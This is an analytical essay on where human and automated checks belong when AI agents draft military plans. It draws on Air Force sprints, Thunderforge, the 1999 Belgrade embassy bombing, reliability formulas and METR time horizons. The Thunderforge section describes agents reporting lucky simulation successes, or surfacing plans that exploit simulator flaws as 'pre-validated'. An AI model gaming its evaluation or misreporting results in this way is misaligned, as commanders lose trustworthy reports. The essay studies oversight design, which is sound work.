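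Whether review helps depends on the quality of the officers' own plans, which replace the ones they reject. If a share *h* of those plans is viable, each bad plan the officers catch gains *h* good plans on average, and each good plan they reject loses 1 − *h*. Review therefore does net harm when they reject more than *h* ÷ (1 − *h*) good plans for every bad one they catch. When *h* is 48%, the limit is 0.92, so officers who reject one good plan for each bad one they catch do slight harm. When *h* is 90%, which an experienced staff on familiar ground might reach, the limit is nine. The officers in the table reject about five good plans for each bad one they catch, so at that level they would improve even the better tool's output.

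Officers can also make plans worse by editing them. If they edit a fifth of the 970 good plans and spoil a tenth of the ones they edit, they create about 19 bad plans, almost as many as the 20 they caught.

There are good reasons to keep the check despite this calculation. The 48% measures how well people wrote plans under pressure, and people can often spot a flaw in a plan they could not have written. The calculation also counts every bad plan equally, although one might lose an aircrew and another might only waste a few minutes. A commander may reasonably accept a slightly worse average to avoid the worst outcomes. The Air Force could usefully publish a third percentage from September, the share of the best tool's plans that were viable after officers had reviewed them.

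Given this calculation, a weaker reviewer should probably reject a plan only for a stated reason, such as a forecast of cloud over the target. An officer who rejects plans on a feeling will throw away many good ones. Requiring a reason will reduce these mistakes and let the tool redraft the plan with that fact included. If the tool redrafted the 117 rejected plans in the second column and 97% of the new ones were good, review would leave about 986 good plans, up from 970.

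But that works only if the tool receives the reason, because a tool that is just asked for another plan will probably repeat its mistake. An officer who plans much worse than the tool can still supply the reason, such as the state of the forest track.

### Three tools in a row

In a May 2026 event, the Air Force linked the three decisions. Software passed data between tools from different companies, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. One tool recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and the last built a course of action around each pairing of action and means.

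This is the kind of error chain that worries Army planners. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time, their errors are unrelated and no later tool repairs them, the final plan is right 73% of the time. At 97% each, it is right 91% of the time. The last tool could produce a coherent plan for the wrong weapon, and a reviewer who saw only that plan would have little reason to object.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who buys the Air Force's command-and-control systems, had argued for the opposite approach in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He wanted to keep early uses narrow so that operators would still have a good sense of what the answer should look like and could second-guess the machine. A chain of three tools is harder to judge by intuition, unless the crew sees each tool's answer before the next tool uses it.

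The Air Force hasn't published enough to show how well crews managed. Battle managers and Space Force officers looked for faults in the tools' logic while the developers sat behind them. One captain said a task that took the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier now took a fifth or a sixth of that time. If a crew fills an hour with five or six such tasks, it has 10 to 12 minutes to read the tools' output and decide on each one. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

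By the July 2026 sprint, software scored runs with and without the tools in real time, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no viability rates. Ohlund said in the same article that the series was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Two competent judges may disagree about whether a plan for such a problem is good, so a percentage like September's will be harder to interpret.

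### A simulator between the agent and the commander

Thunderforge is meant for the slower work of preparing a theatre command's plans for a possible war. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit announced it in March 2025, with agents from Scale AI, software from the defence company Anduril and language models supplied by Microsoft. The unit and Scale told Breaking Defense (2025) that Thunderforge would help draft plans and run AI wargames of alternative courses of action.

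Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026) describes how this kind of planning is supposed to work. A planner describes a course of action in ordinary language. An agent uses the description to run a simulation, analyses the results, and starts new runs with some variables changed. After thousands of runs, the planner receives the options most likely to succeed. At present, a small group of specialists needs days or weeks to run such models, and according to Scale, wargaming is often the first step that staffs abandon in a crisis.

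If the agents did this well, they would restore a check that many staffs skip. The simulator could also be a better check than a language model acting as referee, because people built it separately. Like the game engine that tested COA-GPT's plans, it calculates movement and damage from its own data. If those data show the forest track, it will put the northern column at the bridge at 0630, however persuasive the agent's plan is.

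That independence is easy to lose, because the agents may also prepare the simulation. According to Scale's publicity for Thunderforge, agents can build a scenario in hours that used to take specialists weeks to code. If the agent enters the track as a road, the simulator will return 90 minutes and appear to confirm the error. The terrain, vehicle speeds and weapon data would have to come from a source that the planning agent can't edit.

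Reruns also let an agent report lucky successes. A bad plan that succeeds by luck in one run out of ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty runs. Reporting every run solves that. Searching for the best plan is harder to make safe, because the search also finds plans that benefit from mistakes in the simulator. Suppose the simulator leaves out a culvert's 15-tonne weight limit. Most of 1,000 plans may avoid the culvert, but if ten save time by sending heavy fuel trucks over it, those ten may rank highest, and the commander may see only the top three.

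Scale calls the resulting options "pre-validated". An engineer who checked the few leading plans for unusual features they shared might find the culvert.

### Who measured the 36%

According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Breaking Defense carried an item on agentic planning in October 2026. The item reported that independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" had found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. It also promoted an eBook by Scale AI, which leads Thunderforge.

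Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for the eBook on Defense One, makes a larger claim, that agents cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36%. By the Army's rule of thumb, mission analysis takes less than half of planning time, so a 36% saving there is less than 18% of the whole. Theatre staffs divide their time differently, but for them too, a 36% saving in mission analysis is not a 36% saving in all planning.

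Neither page names the research organisation or points to a test report, so the figure comes only from the vendor's account. It may well be true, since the Fort Leavenworth students and the 3rd Mobile Brigade also saved time on mission analysis. But readers can't tell how many teams took part, which models they used, or who graded the output. Like the 60% equivalence at Fort Leavenworth, "equal quality" doesn't show how many errors each team made.

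In *Agentic Warfare*, a short policy paper on wargaming, Scale AI itself complains of "too little comparative evidence" and wants every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without agents. It proposes measuring planning speed, the quality of courses of action, and how well staffs identify risks. That list leaves out the most important measure for a checkpoint, which is how many errors each staff catches. A wargame could test this by planting a few known errors in the documents.

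### Smaller staffs and later corrections

Supporters of these programmes argue that headquarters must be reorganised to benefit from faster tools. Jensen's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that smaller, faster staffs generate better options more quickly than larger traditional ones. Every extra section adds another meeting and another version of the plan to reconcile. Scale warns that Russia could seize ground in the first 72 hours of a crisis while NATO's large staffs are still working out what has happened. A careful plan finished on the fourth day would then be too late to help, and a quick plan with some errors may be better than none.

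This argument is strongest for air battle management. If people need 19 minutes to plan against a target that will move in ten, a long review amounts to letting it go. Some checks can also be fast. A programmed rule that blocks infrared weapons when the forecast is cloudy takes no noticeable time and isn't affected by fatigue.

The reply is that staff can use an hour saved to act sooner or to check the work, but not both. Scale concedes part of this in its July paper, where it warns of "wrong influence", meaning recommendations that shorten deliberation or draw attention away from something important. Jensen also wants people to verify the agents' recommendations and take over if networks fail, but a smaller staff has fewer people for either job. Commanders also have reasons to defer to the AI. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief points out that if the military punishes a commander who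 overrules the AI and then loses, others will learn to follow it.

Agents can rewrite an order in minutes, but units still need time to carry out the change. When the company commander found the travel-time error at 2100, the battalion had five hours to correct it. Suppose instead that agents let the staff compress its planning and issue the order at 0130, and somebody questions the march time at 0215. It is already too late to take the northern route, and the battalion would have to leave by 0300 on the southern one. That leaves 45 minutes for the staff to switch routes and for three companies to hear about the change, turn their vehicles towards another road and sort out their fuel trucks.

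The battalion can't arrive on time by either route if it leaves after 0300. The order has the column leaving at 0330, so the last chance to correct the mistake passes before any vehicle moves, while the plan still appears to be on schedule.

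## Where the checks would have to stand

The battalion at the bridge could hold all five checkpoints on schedule and still arrive ninety minutes late. The cases alone can't show whether adding a check or holding the same checks earlier would have helped, because nobody counted the errors that got through. A few invented numbers make these two options easier to compare.

### Twenty tasks and one reviewer

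If a staff gives its agents twenty tasks in one planning cycle, and each task has a 2% chance of adding a serious error that later work builds on, the chance that all twenty go right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. The other 33% of plans would contain at least one serious error.

A reviewer then reads the finished plan and has an 80% chance of catching each error. This cuts the chance of an uncaught error to 0.4% per task and the share of flawed plans to 1 − 0.996²⁰, or 7.7%.

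That figure holds only if the check is independent. Human reliability analysis, a field that developed around nuclear power plants, estimates how often people fail at critical tasks. It includes rules for cases where one person's failure makes the next person's more likely. In the table, N is the reviewer's ordinary miss rate, here 20%.

| Dependence between error and check | Miss rate | With N = 20% | Flawed plans |
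|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 20% | 7.7% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 24% | 9.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 31% | 11.8% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 60% | 21.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 33.2% |

The formulas are rough because they rest on expert judgment. Analysts choose a row based on factors such as how close together the two tasks are and whether the second person has any information that the first lacked. An officer who reads an agent's draft immediately, with only the documents the agent had, belongs near the bottom of the table. The section chiefs at Fort Polk were probably near the top when they compared phase lines with the division's order.

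The Army has five checkpoints, and five independent checks that each catch 80% of errors would let through about one flawed plan in 8,000. But suppose a tenth of the errors come from a source everybody uses, such as the terrain overlay, and no checker who relies on that source can catch them. One check then leaves 10.6% of plans flawed, two leave 5.3%, and five leave 3.9%, so the last three checks together remove the flaws from less than 1.5 percentage points of plans. If the staff instead keeps two checks and adds one person who compares the shared facts with a different source and catches 80% of the errors in them, only 2.2% of plans remain flawed.

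### The wrong building in Belgrade

A documented case of such dependence involved no AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to Congress that July in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999).

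The CIA had the agency's street address but needed coordinates. Its three maps did not show the building, so an officer estimated the position with a land navigation technique that soldiers use to locate distant points. The technique gives only an approximate location and was unsuitable for bombing. The officer picked the wrong building, and a series of checks then missed the error:

- Three meetings at the CIA reviewed the target. Nobody described the method or asked about it, and the location "took on the mantle of fact".
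- Reviewers at the US military's European headquarters and on the Joint Staff in Washington received a package with no warning about the location, so they assumed it was accurate.
- These reviewers compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made for the same target, which Tenet calls a circular process.
- Other staff looked for embassies and hospitals nearby. Every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at its address from before 1996, about four miles away.
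- Satellite images showed no flags, seals or other markings of an embassy.

Some American officials had visited the embassy at its new address, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the address correctly. Nobody consulted either source, because nobody was looking for the embassy.

One intelligence officer did have independent knowledge. He had heard of the target by chance and remembered that the agency's headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. That evening he found information that supported his view, but he left for training before he could pass it on. When he returned on the afternoon of 7 May, he learned that the building was on that night's list and called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. The people he spoke to say they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but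 was still a legitimate target. His doubt never reached a senior manager who might have stopped the strike.

John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, testified on the same day that the officials who approve targets normally ask whether a target is legitimate and what else a bomb might damage, but not how anyone located it (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). Hamre thought senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had named the method, which is plausible but easier to believe in hindsight. In the process's favour, he knew of no other such mistake among some 900 targets. Many targets, such as oil refineries, are hard to confuse with anything else, so the gap in the checks seldom mattered.

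The CIA did not normally put together such a target package on its own, and Tenet called this one precedent-setting. The reviewers treated it like the packages they were used to getting from organisations that located targets routinely. Army staffs are in a similar position with AI agents. An inexperienced officer who doubts a travel time may say so or leave the line blank, but the captains of the 3rd Mobile Brigade, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, warn of "hidden confidence", meaning polished output that is wrong and shows no sign of it.

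### Moving a check

Changing when the same checks happen does not by itself change how many errors they catch, although the Belgrade case might suggest holding them earlier. One review of all twenty tasks at the end leaves 7.7% of plans flawed. Four reviews, one after every five tasks and each covering only those five, also leave 7.7%, because each error is still reviewed once, with the same chance of being found.

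Checking after each group of five tasks does reduce rework. If the staff has to redo everything from the faulty task onward, it redoes an average of 10.5 tasks when the error is found at the end of all twenty, but only three when it is found at the end of its group. For an error in the first task, the staff redoes twenty tasks instead of five if the error isn't found until the end.

In practice the catch rate also falls as later work hides the error. Singh and Pawar measured a rate of 72.0% near the source and 50.9% at the end of the chain. At those rates, an early check on the twenty tasks would leave 10.6% of plans flawed, and a check on the final product would leave 17.9% flawed. The exact figures probably won't hold for a staff, but early checks are still likely to catch more errors than late ones.

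Some errors can't appear early, however. The fuel shortage at Fort Leavenworth appeared in the sixth turn of the wargame, when consumption and deliveries coincided at the same base. Two companies' plans can conflict only once both exist. The case for an early check is strongest for single facts, such as a speed or an address, because any error in them exists as soon as someone writes them down.

### Too far along in Baghdad

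A check can also come in time and still change nothing, if the people in charge are unwilling to go back. In October 2010 a team of planners from Fort Leavenworth joined the headquarters of US forces in Iraq, which was writing the order for withdrawal by 31 December 2011. The staff had prepared two courses of action. In one, American divisions would train all the Iraqi divisions in their areas, and in the other they would concentrate on a selected few. The team saw little difference between the two and told the director of planning and two more senior officers. The team recalls in *21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming* that all three felt they were "too far along in the process" to go back.

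Army doctrine requires courses of action to be clearly different, so the visitors had found a recognised fault. The headquarters had also asked them to come. The withdrawal deadline was more than a year away, although the order had to be ready much sooner. But the officers who would have had to send the work back were also responsible for it. They could see the work of starting again more easily than the value of an option nobody had drawn up.

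The team therefore strengthened the later steps. Before the first wargames, a group trained in critical thinking led a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. The commanding general then asked for a combination of the two courses of action instead of choosing one. This suggests that the missing alternatives mattered, although a commander might also have combined two good options.

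The planners held another wargame in December, after the general's decision and before anyone wrote the order. They scheduled four days for it and kept a fifth in reserve, which they used to settle problems such as how to keep medical evacuation available everywhere. Few staffs plan a reserve like this, though it is an easy way to leave time to act on what a check finds. The team also required anyone who raised a problem to help solve it. That gets problems solved, but it may also discourage a tired captain from raising them.

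The participants wrote this account, and they offer the orderly withdrawal as evidence that the wargames worked. But they had no comparison case, and they note that none of the players foresaw the Arab Spring. The account is better evidence of how a staff behaves after someone finds a fault. AI agents could have removed most of the stated obstacle by drafting a third and fourth course of action in minutes, but the officers would still have had to tell a general that the options they had been preparing were too alike.

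Three senior officers are unlikely to judge this neutrally when it comes up. A staff could agree before a check which findings will send the plan back, such as a march time that is wrong by more than 30 minutes. The captains from Fort Polk similarly advise units to put limits on AI in their written procedures before they come under operational pressure.

### Saved states

Operators of large computers also have to choose between stopping often and losing a lot of work. A program that runs for weeks periodically saves a copy of its state, and after a crash it restarts from the latest copy. Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006 worked out how far apart the copies should be. Let C be the time one copy takes, M the average time between crashes and T the time between copies. Copying takes up a share C ÷ T of the program's time. A crash destroys half an interval of work on average, which loses a further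 share T ÷ 2M. The total time lost is smallest when T = √(2CM).

Unlike a crash, a wrong march time goes unnoticed until a review finds it. The staff then has to redo all the work since the last review, whereas a crash loses half an interval on average. If each review takes time V, reviews are T apart, and errors occur on average every M hours, the fraction of time lost to reviews and rework is V ÷ T + T ÷ M, which is smallest when T = √(VM). Suppose each of the twenty tasks replaces an hour of staff work and has a 2% chance of error, so that one error occurs every 50 hours on average. If a review takes half an hour, the best interval is √(0.5 × 50) = 5 hours, or one review after every five tasks.

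Checks should be spaced by the amount of work replaced, not by clock time. For the mission analysis brief at Fort Leavenworth, one hour of generation replaced about 70 person-hours of staff work. One review for every five hours replaced would mean fourteen reviews, or seven hours of checking. This would still save most of the labour, but it would use up much of the time saved unless several officers shared the checking. At least one review would have to come between the agent that wrote the estimates and the agent that built a timeline on them, because the speed of 20 kilometres an hour disappeared from the slides after that point.

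If a program saves its state after an undetected fault, the copy contains the fault, and every restart brings it back. Designers of fault-tolerant systems therefore verify a state before they save it. In a staff, an approved product serves as the saved state, because people return to it when something later doesn't fit. If the fire support officer thinks the artillery schedule looks odd and checks it against an approved timeline that wrongly shows a departure at 0330, the schedule will seem right.

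By this rule, someone needs to verify the facts before the mission analysis brief, because that brief produces the first approved facts and comes before all five checkpoints. Nobody can verify everything, but an approval can record what people checked. For the northern route, it might record that an officer measured the distance on the map, that the speed came from the overlay, and that nobody had seen the track. The target package for Belgrade had no such record.

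### A vote at every step

A staff could in theory check every step instead of reviewing work every few hours. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution.

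Each call to the model received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and produced a single move. The system collected answers until one led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because a long answer to a simple step is usually a sign of faulty reasoning. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model related to the one Weist's students used, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

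If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree, the vote is right with probability 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ), where k is the required lead. For the staff's tasks, where p is 98% and k is three, the vote is wrong about once in 118,000 tasks. About one plan in 5,900 would then contain an error, compared with one in three without any check.

Only some staff work meets the conditions for voting. A step needs one correct answer, so that votes can match, and it has to be small enough that a correct answer is likely. Copying a unit's designation, listing the tasks in one paragraph of an order, and calculating a time from a distance and a speed all qualify, but designing a course of action does not. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight and tested only execution, with the strategy supplied.

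The errors also have to be independent. In two test runs over 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. But in the full puzzle it gave two wrong answers to the same step more often than chance would explain, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the problem, which was mild because every call received a true description of the disks. When agents calculate the northern march from an overlay that shows a road, almost every vote will be for 90 minutes. If each try has a 40% chance of being right and every wrong try gives the same answer, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right one 23% of the time, which is worse than trying once.

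Votes could still help a staff that uses disagreement between runs to decide what to check. If nine of ten runs find the same tasks in an annex and one finds an extra task, an officer can read that annex. This adds little time because the runs happen in parallel. If all ten agree, the model is reading the document consistently, and the staff has reason to move on to checking whether the document is right.

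### Agents that can work for 27 hours

Better agents make fewer errors, so a staff might expect to check them less often. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task a model can handle. It times people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. That is longer than the 23 hours the 3rd Mobile Brigade took to produce an order.

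An agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task. If failures come at a steady rate, it fails on average once every 39 hours of work and has a 2.5% chance of failing a one-hour task, slightly worse than the invented 2%. A run of twenty such tasks would include at least one failure 40% of the time. If each review takes half an hour, the best interval between reviews is 4.4 hours. One more doubling of the horizon would lengthen the interval to 6.2 hours and a second to 8.8, because the interval grows with the square root of the horizon. Better agents therefore allow wider spacing, but at the current pace the interval takes about seven months to double.

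The steady rate is a simplification. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as those taking 30, and that difficulty rises steadily after that. If staff work follows the same pattern, cutting a half-hour task into two-minute pieces adds chances to fail without making each piece much more reliable, unless the staff also votes on every piece.

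The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by a blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error would change the spacing between checks by a factor of only about 1.5, because the spacing varies with the square root of the horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam (2026), found a much larger gap when it compared estimates derived from METR's scale with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap were similar for staff work, a 27-hour horizon would shrink to under an hour, and a half-hour review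 would take nearly as long as the work it covered.

Planning also includes work that nobody can score automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing where to cross a river is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program, although neither of those tasks measures military planning.

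Two of the invented quantities would not improve with the model. A better model would still make errors in the order and the overlay, and at a tenth of the original rate these alone would spoil 3.9% of plans. The number of tasks will probably rise too. If the staff gives the agent 200 tasks instead of 20, an error rate of 0.2% per task would again leave 33% of plans flawed.

### The earliest check for each error

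The errors in the cases first become visible at different points, and different people can notice them. The table places each check at the earliest point when the necessary information is available.

| Error and where it occurred | Earliest check that could expose it | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| March time calculated with the wrong speed (Fort Polk drafts had travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes) | A fresh calculation from distance, surface and vehicle, before the mission analysis brief | A movement planner who has not seen the draft's figure |
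| Wrong fact in a source everybody uses (Belgrade) | A second source or a look at the ground, requested with the first warning order | Scouts, engineers, or anyone who has been there |
| Missing task or risk (the agents' brief at Fort Leavenworth) | Comparison with a list that people made from the order | Section chiefs |
| Subject nobody raised (Taiwan, at the War College) | A pre-mortem, before the team consults a model | Someone from outside the team |
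| Plan without the resources for it (War College game) | A feasibility calculation when the staff screens the courses of action | The supply officer, or a program with the stocks and delivery dates |
| Infrared weapon proposed without allowing for cloud (Air Force sprint) | A fixed rule, applied as the tool proposes each option | A program with the weather forecast |
| Referee that favours its own side (Fort Leavenworth wargames) | The same fight with the two sides exchanged, before the wargame | An officer who did not write the plan |
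| Enemy missing from part of the ground (Objective Omaha) | A wargame that starts at the assembly area | An officer or an agent with orders to defeat the plan |
| Swapped phase lines, wrong units, invented names (Fort Polk) | Comparison of each line of the draft with the division's order and the map | A program or a second agent, with a section chief for anything that doesn't match |
| Subordinate who would act against the intent (Shattuck's experiment) | "What if" questions at the backbrief | The commander, after answering them first |

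Only two of the ten checks, the wargame that starts at the assembly area and the questions at the backbrief, take place at any of the five existing checkpoints. The other eight come before or between the checkpoints, and most need one or two people with a document the drafter didn't use. The rows show what kinds of error occurred but not how often, so a staff can't use them to predict where most of its errors will be. The decision brief, the confirmation brief and the rehearsal can still catch what the earlier checks miss. The confirmation brief is also still the first chance to catch a time that a company commander misheard.

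### Four proposals

Officers and researchers have proposed several ways to improve the checks. In the table's terms, each one covers some rows and leaves others open.

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think through a problem before they give it to a model. This gives the staff a list or a plan that the model could not have influenced, which helps with missing tasks and subjects nobody raised. It does not help with a wrong overlay, because people read the same overlay. It also takes time that a staff may have bought the tool to save.

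The proposal is hardest to follow when officers work outside their own field, which is also when a staff most needs it. Such an officer has little to write down before asking the model and little knowledge for judging its answer. At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, some students had a language model in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that an Army artillery officer was much more eager to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner than when he worked in his own field. In the largest exercise, where many students held jobs they knew, they often found the model's answers redundant. A battalion could give an officer outside his field half an hour with an expert from another unit before the model produces anything.

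The captains from Fort Polk recommend a named validator for each class of product. Each office that handled the Belgrade target was responsible for its own stage, and the location passed through all of them because none was responsible for it. Hamre suggested a possible remedy: every target folder would describe how someone had located the target, with a higher standard for office buildings in cities than for refineries. On a staff that adopted this idea, a validator would sign for the source and method behind a figure as well as for the document it appears in. One line would be enough for a paved road that everyone has driven, but a forest track would need evidence. Hamre also warned that checks have to leave room for efficient operations in wartime, and keeping the higher standard for hard cases is a reasonable way to do that.

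A separate referee for the wargame would prevent a planning model from judging its own work, and a simulation with its own terrain data would be a better referee than a second language model. The Baghdad wargame suggests that separate knowledge matters more than separate software. Officers from the intelligence staff played the enemy and the Iraqi government, a team that studied Iraqi society played the population, and a representative of the US embassy took part. Each of them could draw on information the planners had not written to raise objections. A staff with only one model can still withhold the planning agents' products from the referee and give it the original order, the movement tables and the latest reconnaissance report.

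Chapa and Cantu propose having AI check the people. They would require planning teams to bring in a model's output at set points, such as the initial mission analysis, the comparison of courses of action and the risk assessment. Their main aim was to stop teams from ignoring the tool, and the college did not measure whether the tool found errors. The mission analysis and risk assessment are also sensible points to check for errors, but by the time teams compare courses of action, a wrong speed has already affected the scores.

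The strongest argument for this proposal is that the check could take little time. If a model can compare a draft with every annex in three minutes, the best interval between checks, by the formula for silent errors, is about an hour and a half of work instead of five hours. The check could then follow almost every task. It works best on plans that people wrote, because the model had no part in their mistakes, and much less well on drafts from the same model. At Fort Polk, people made the courses of action and used a model to question them, which is better than the reverse.

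An AI check can also give a plan undeserved authority, as happened in the War College game. Staffs could reduce this risk by having the tool list only the problems it finds and the documents it compared, without declaring the plan sound. Officers would then know that an empty list means only that the tool found no problems in those documents.

These proposals work well together, since people can frame the problem while a model compares documents, but none of them corrects the overlay unless someone looks beyond the headquarters' own files. In the river-crossing example, the staff could list the facts both routes depend on and mark the ones nobody has seen firsthand. If the staff sends its first warning order an hour after the brigade's order arrives, a scout vehicle can leave at the same time. The scouts would cover the 20 kilometres of road in an hour and, at five kilometres an hour, the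 first kilometre of track in twelve minutes. They could then radio back the real speed from nine kilometres short of the bridge, a little over two hours after the brigade's order arrived, while the 90-minute figure is still only one line in the working papers.
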